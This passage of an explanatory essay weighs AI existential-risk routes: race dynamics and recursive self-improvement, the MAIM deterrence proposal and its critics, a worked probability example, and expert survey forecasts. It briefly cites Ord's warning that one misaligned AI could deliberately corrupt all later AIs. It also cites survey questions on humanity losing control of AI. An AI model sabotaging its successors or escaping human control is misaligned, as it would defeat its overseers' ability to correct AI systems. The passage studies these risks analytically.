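A race can help bring on an intelligence explosion. Companies want AI that does AI research partly because it could put them ahead, and such AI also makes a lead more valuable. Ord points out that recursive self-improvement would widen the gap between the leader and a rival a few months behind, making it more likely that one winner takes everything. A three-month lead now amounts to three months of progress, but if the leader's research ran ten times as fast, it would amount to thirty months of progress at today's pace. That prospect gives every company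 a stronger reason to automate its research before the others do.

Ord adds two dangers that make mistakes harder to correct. If each new model is a much bigger jump than the last, society may never get to learn from the harm that moderately powerful AI does. A single misaligned AI could also deliberately corrupt all the AIs that come after it.

Fear of a rival's intelligence explosion can, in turn, lead to war. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into an unbeatable advantage. Delaney summarises their forecast in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*. Great powers will fear for their survival and stop each other by force, with cyberattacks on data centres or even physical strikes on the computers and power supplies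 used for training, according to this summary.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They hope the threat will keep the peace, because a state that expects its rivals to wreck any bid for superintelligence has little reason to make one. They also propose precautions, such as telling rivals in advance which actions would provoke which responses, building data centres far from cities, and letting other states see what the data centres are doing.

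The main objections concern whether this would work:

- States may not be able to see how far a rival has got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the three admit. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but not whether the computers inside are answering customers' questions or designing a successor.
- Nobody knows where the line is. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, argues that nuclear deterrence had features that MAIM lacks, including clear red lines and a dependable way to retaliate. It may also be hard to tell who carried out an attack, or whether a failed training run was sabotage at all.
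- Deterrence requires a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat to act when someone crosses it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, from the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, concludes that the proposal doesn't yet meet the conditions for stable deterrence.
- Better security could make matters worse. If AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns, only the threat of ballistic attack would be left, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

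Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right measures could make this less dangerous. That is a reasonable defence of the precautions, but if the critics are right that states can't see each other's progress, a frightened government might still attack a project that was never a threat.

The fear could start a war even if an intelligence explosion is impossible, because a government that wrongly believes its rival is months away from superintelligence has the same reason to strike as one that is right. Even if Thorstad is correct about E3, this war is no less likely unless governments agree with him. Someone who warns of such a war still has to show that it would escalate to the most destructive weapons and that humanity could never recover (M3 and M4).

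### A worked example

The numbers in this example are made up only to show the method. Suppose there is a 50% chance that rivalry will go unrestrained. The table gives the chance of an existential catastrophe in each case.

| | Unrestrained rivalry | Restrained rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| By the explosion route | 10% | 1% |
| By the ordinary routes | 6% | 1% |
| By at least one of them | 15.4% | 1.99% |

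To get the last row, we treat the routes as independent once we know whether rivalry is restrained. If rivalry is unrestrained, the chance of escaping both dangers is 0.90 × 0.94, or 84.6%, which leaves a 15.4% chance of catastrophe. If rivalry is restrained, the chance of escape is 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.01%, which leaves a 1.99% chance. The two cases are equally likely, so the total risk is the average of the two, about 8.7%.

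If we ruled out an explosion, only the ordinary routes would be left, and the risk would be 3.5%, halfway between 6% and 1%. If we restrained rivalry instead, we would certainly be in the right-hand column, with a risk of 2.0%. So restraining rivalry helps more here, even though the explosion route is more dangerous.

Ruling out an explosion cuts the risk by 5.2 percentage points, and restraining rivalry cuts it by 6.7. Adding the two cuts gives 11.9 points, more than the whole risk, because the sum counts the danger of an explosion during unrestrained rivalry twice. If we did both, the risk would be 1%.

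Adding the routes would have given 5.5% + 3.5% = 9.0%, close to the correct 8.7%. The error grows with the probabilities. If the chance of catastrophe under unrestrained rivalry were 60% by the explosion route and 50% by the ordinary routes, adding would give 56%, while the correct total would be 41%. Allowing for overlap but treating the routes as independent, even though they share a cause, would give 48%.

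### When the order reverses

Restraining rivalry isn't always the better choice. Each row of this table changes one number in the example:

| Change | Total risk | If we rule out an explosion | If we restrain rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7% | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Explosion route has a 4% chance even with restrained rivalry | 10.2% | 3.5% | 5.0% |
| Ordinary routes have only a 2% chance with unrestrained rivalry | 6.9% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
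| Unrestrained rivalry is only 10% likely | 3.3% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Explosion route has a 40% chance with unrestrained rivalry | 22.8% | 3.5% | 2.0% |

The second row suits someone who thinks even a careful developer with no competitors would probably lose control of a superintelligence. Restraint then helps too little, and the order reverses once this chance is above about 2.5%. The third row suits someone who expects humanity to recover from wars and dependence on AI.

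In the last row, making an explosion four times as dangerous during a race more than doubles the total risk, but it doesn't change which measure is better, because either measure removes that danger completely. Two people could therefore disagree widely about the 10% in the original example and still agree on which measure to take first.

In practice, nobody can abolish rivalry. If a treaty cut the chance of unrestrained rivalry from 50% to 25%, the risk would fall only to 5.3%, and ruling out an explosion would lower it further. The treaty would have to cut that chance to about 11% to lower the risk as much.

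The 3.5% risk estimated with an explosion ruled out is also too low if human engineers might build superintelligence slowly. If half of the explosion route's danger remained for that reason, the risk would be 6.1%.

The assumption of independence can also fail. If 2 of the 6 percentage points for the ordinary routes came from wars to stop a rival's AI project, then convincing every government that an explosion was impossible would also prevent those wars, and the risk would fall to 2.5%. If an explosion were proved impossible but governments ignored the proof, the risk would be 3.5%.

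### What AI researchers have said

Real estimates are much messier. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, about 15% of those they contacted. All had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Each person answered only some of the questions. Several questions refer to *high-level machine intelligence*, the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

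| Question | Answers | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Is the argument for an intelligence explosion broadly correct? | 299 | "41–60%" likely |
| Explosive technological progress within 2 years of high-level machine intelligence | 298 | 20% |
| The same within 30 years | 297 | 80% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 2 years of that point | 281 | 10% |
| The same within 30 years | 282 | 60% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% |
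| The same within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | 661 | 10% |

The explosion argument in the first question was weaker than E3. It was that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast within five years. Researchers thought this about as likely as not, but gave AI only a 10% chance of being vastly better than humans two years after high-level machine intelligence. They found superintelligence much more plausible if it took decades.

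Grace and colleagues also asked 1,345 people how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The share who answered "substantial" or "extreme" was 86% for false information, 73% for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, and 71% for worsening inequality. The last two figures are relevant to D3, but they aren't probabilities. As Grace and colleagues note, people might be concerned about a scenario because they think it is likely or because it would be terrible.

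The wording made a large difference. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Yet the median estimate for it was 10%, against 5% for the broader question. Different people answered the two questions, and the mention of control may have brought a vivid scenario to mind. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when people first saw examples of the odds of unlikely events.

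Wording also affected the forecasts of progress. The combined answers gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same thing, and Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the gap.

### Newer forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Its latest results on catastrophic risk come from May and June 2026. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid.

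In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant, which already looks outdated for mathematics and AI research. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work. AI could reach that level without an intelligence explosion, so the difference of 8 percentage points isn't an estimate of the explosion route. Forecasters thought faster progress would leave society less time to adapt, which is relevant to E6. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything so deadly happened.

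Other answers concern the ordinary routes. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert also gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. That would be some evidence for D3, but not for D4, since authoritarian governments can fall.

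For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues consulted 272 experts in late 2025 and asked directly about rivalry. The experts rated only the risks they knew about. On average, they gave "competitive dynamics", meaning a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe AI, a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. With practical, cost-effective safety measures, their average estimate fell to 7%. For misaligned AI, it fell by 8 percentage points to 9%. The experts may think races are easier to restrain, but Saeri and colleagues warn that a risk with a higher starting estimate also has more room to fall.

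It is hard to know whose forecasts to trust. The institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project with 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group, all experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Past accuracy doesn't settle the matter, because the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. Both groups had underestimated AI's progress on three benchmarks, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

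### Three mistakes with these figures

Adding the probabilities of overlapping risks can give a total above 100%. The experts consulted by Saeri and colleagues gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, which adds up to at least 180%. Treating the risks as independent would give at least an 85% chance of one or more catastrophes. Saeri and colleagues warn against both calculations, because the risks are probably correlated and the experts weren't asked for the chance that at least one would happen. Their list includes competitive dynamics as a separate risk from weapons and misaligned AI, although a race could contribute to either.

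It is also a mistake to treat figures for catastrophe and extinction as interchangeable, because each covers a different outcome. Saeri and colleagues count a loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, even if nobody dies. The Forecasting Research Institute's 10% is for an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity, which most people would survive. The 5% from Grace and colleagues covers extinction but also permanent disempowerment, which might kill nobody.

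Finally, people often treat a refutation of one route as a refutation of all of them. In the worked example, disproving E3 only lowers the risk from 8.7% to 3.5%. The effect of a refutation depends on which routes share the premise. Evidence that a country can rebuild after a nuclear war would weaken M4 but not the explosion route. Evidence that competing companies and armies reliably stop when they find a dangerous fault would weaken all three routes.
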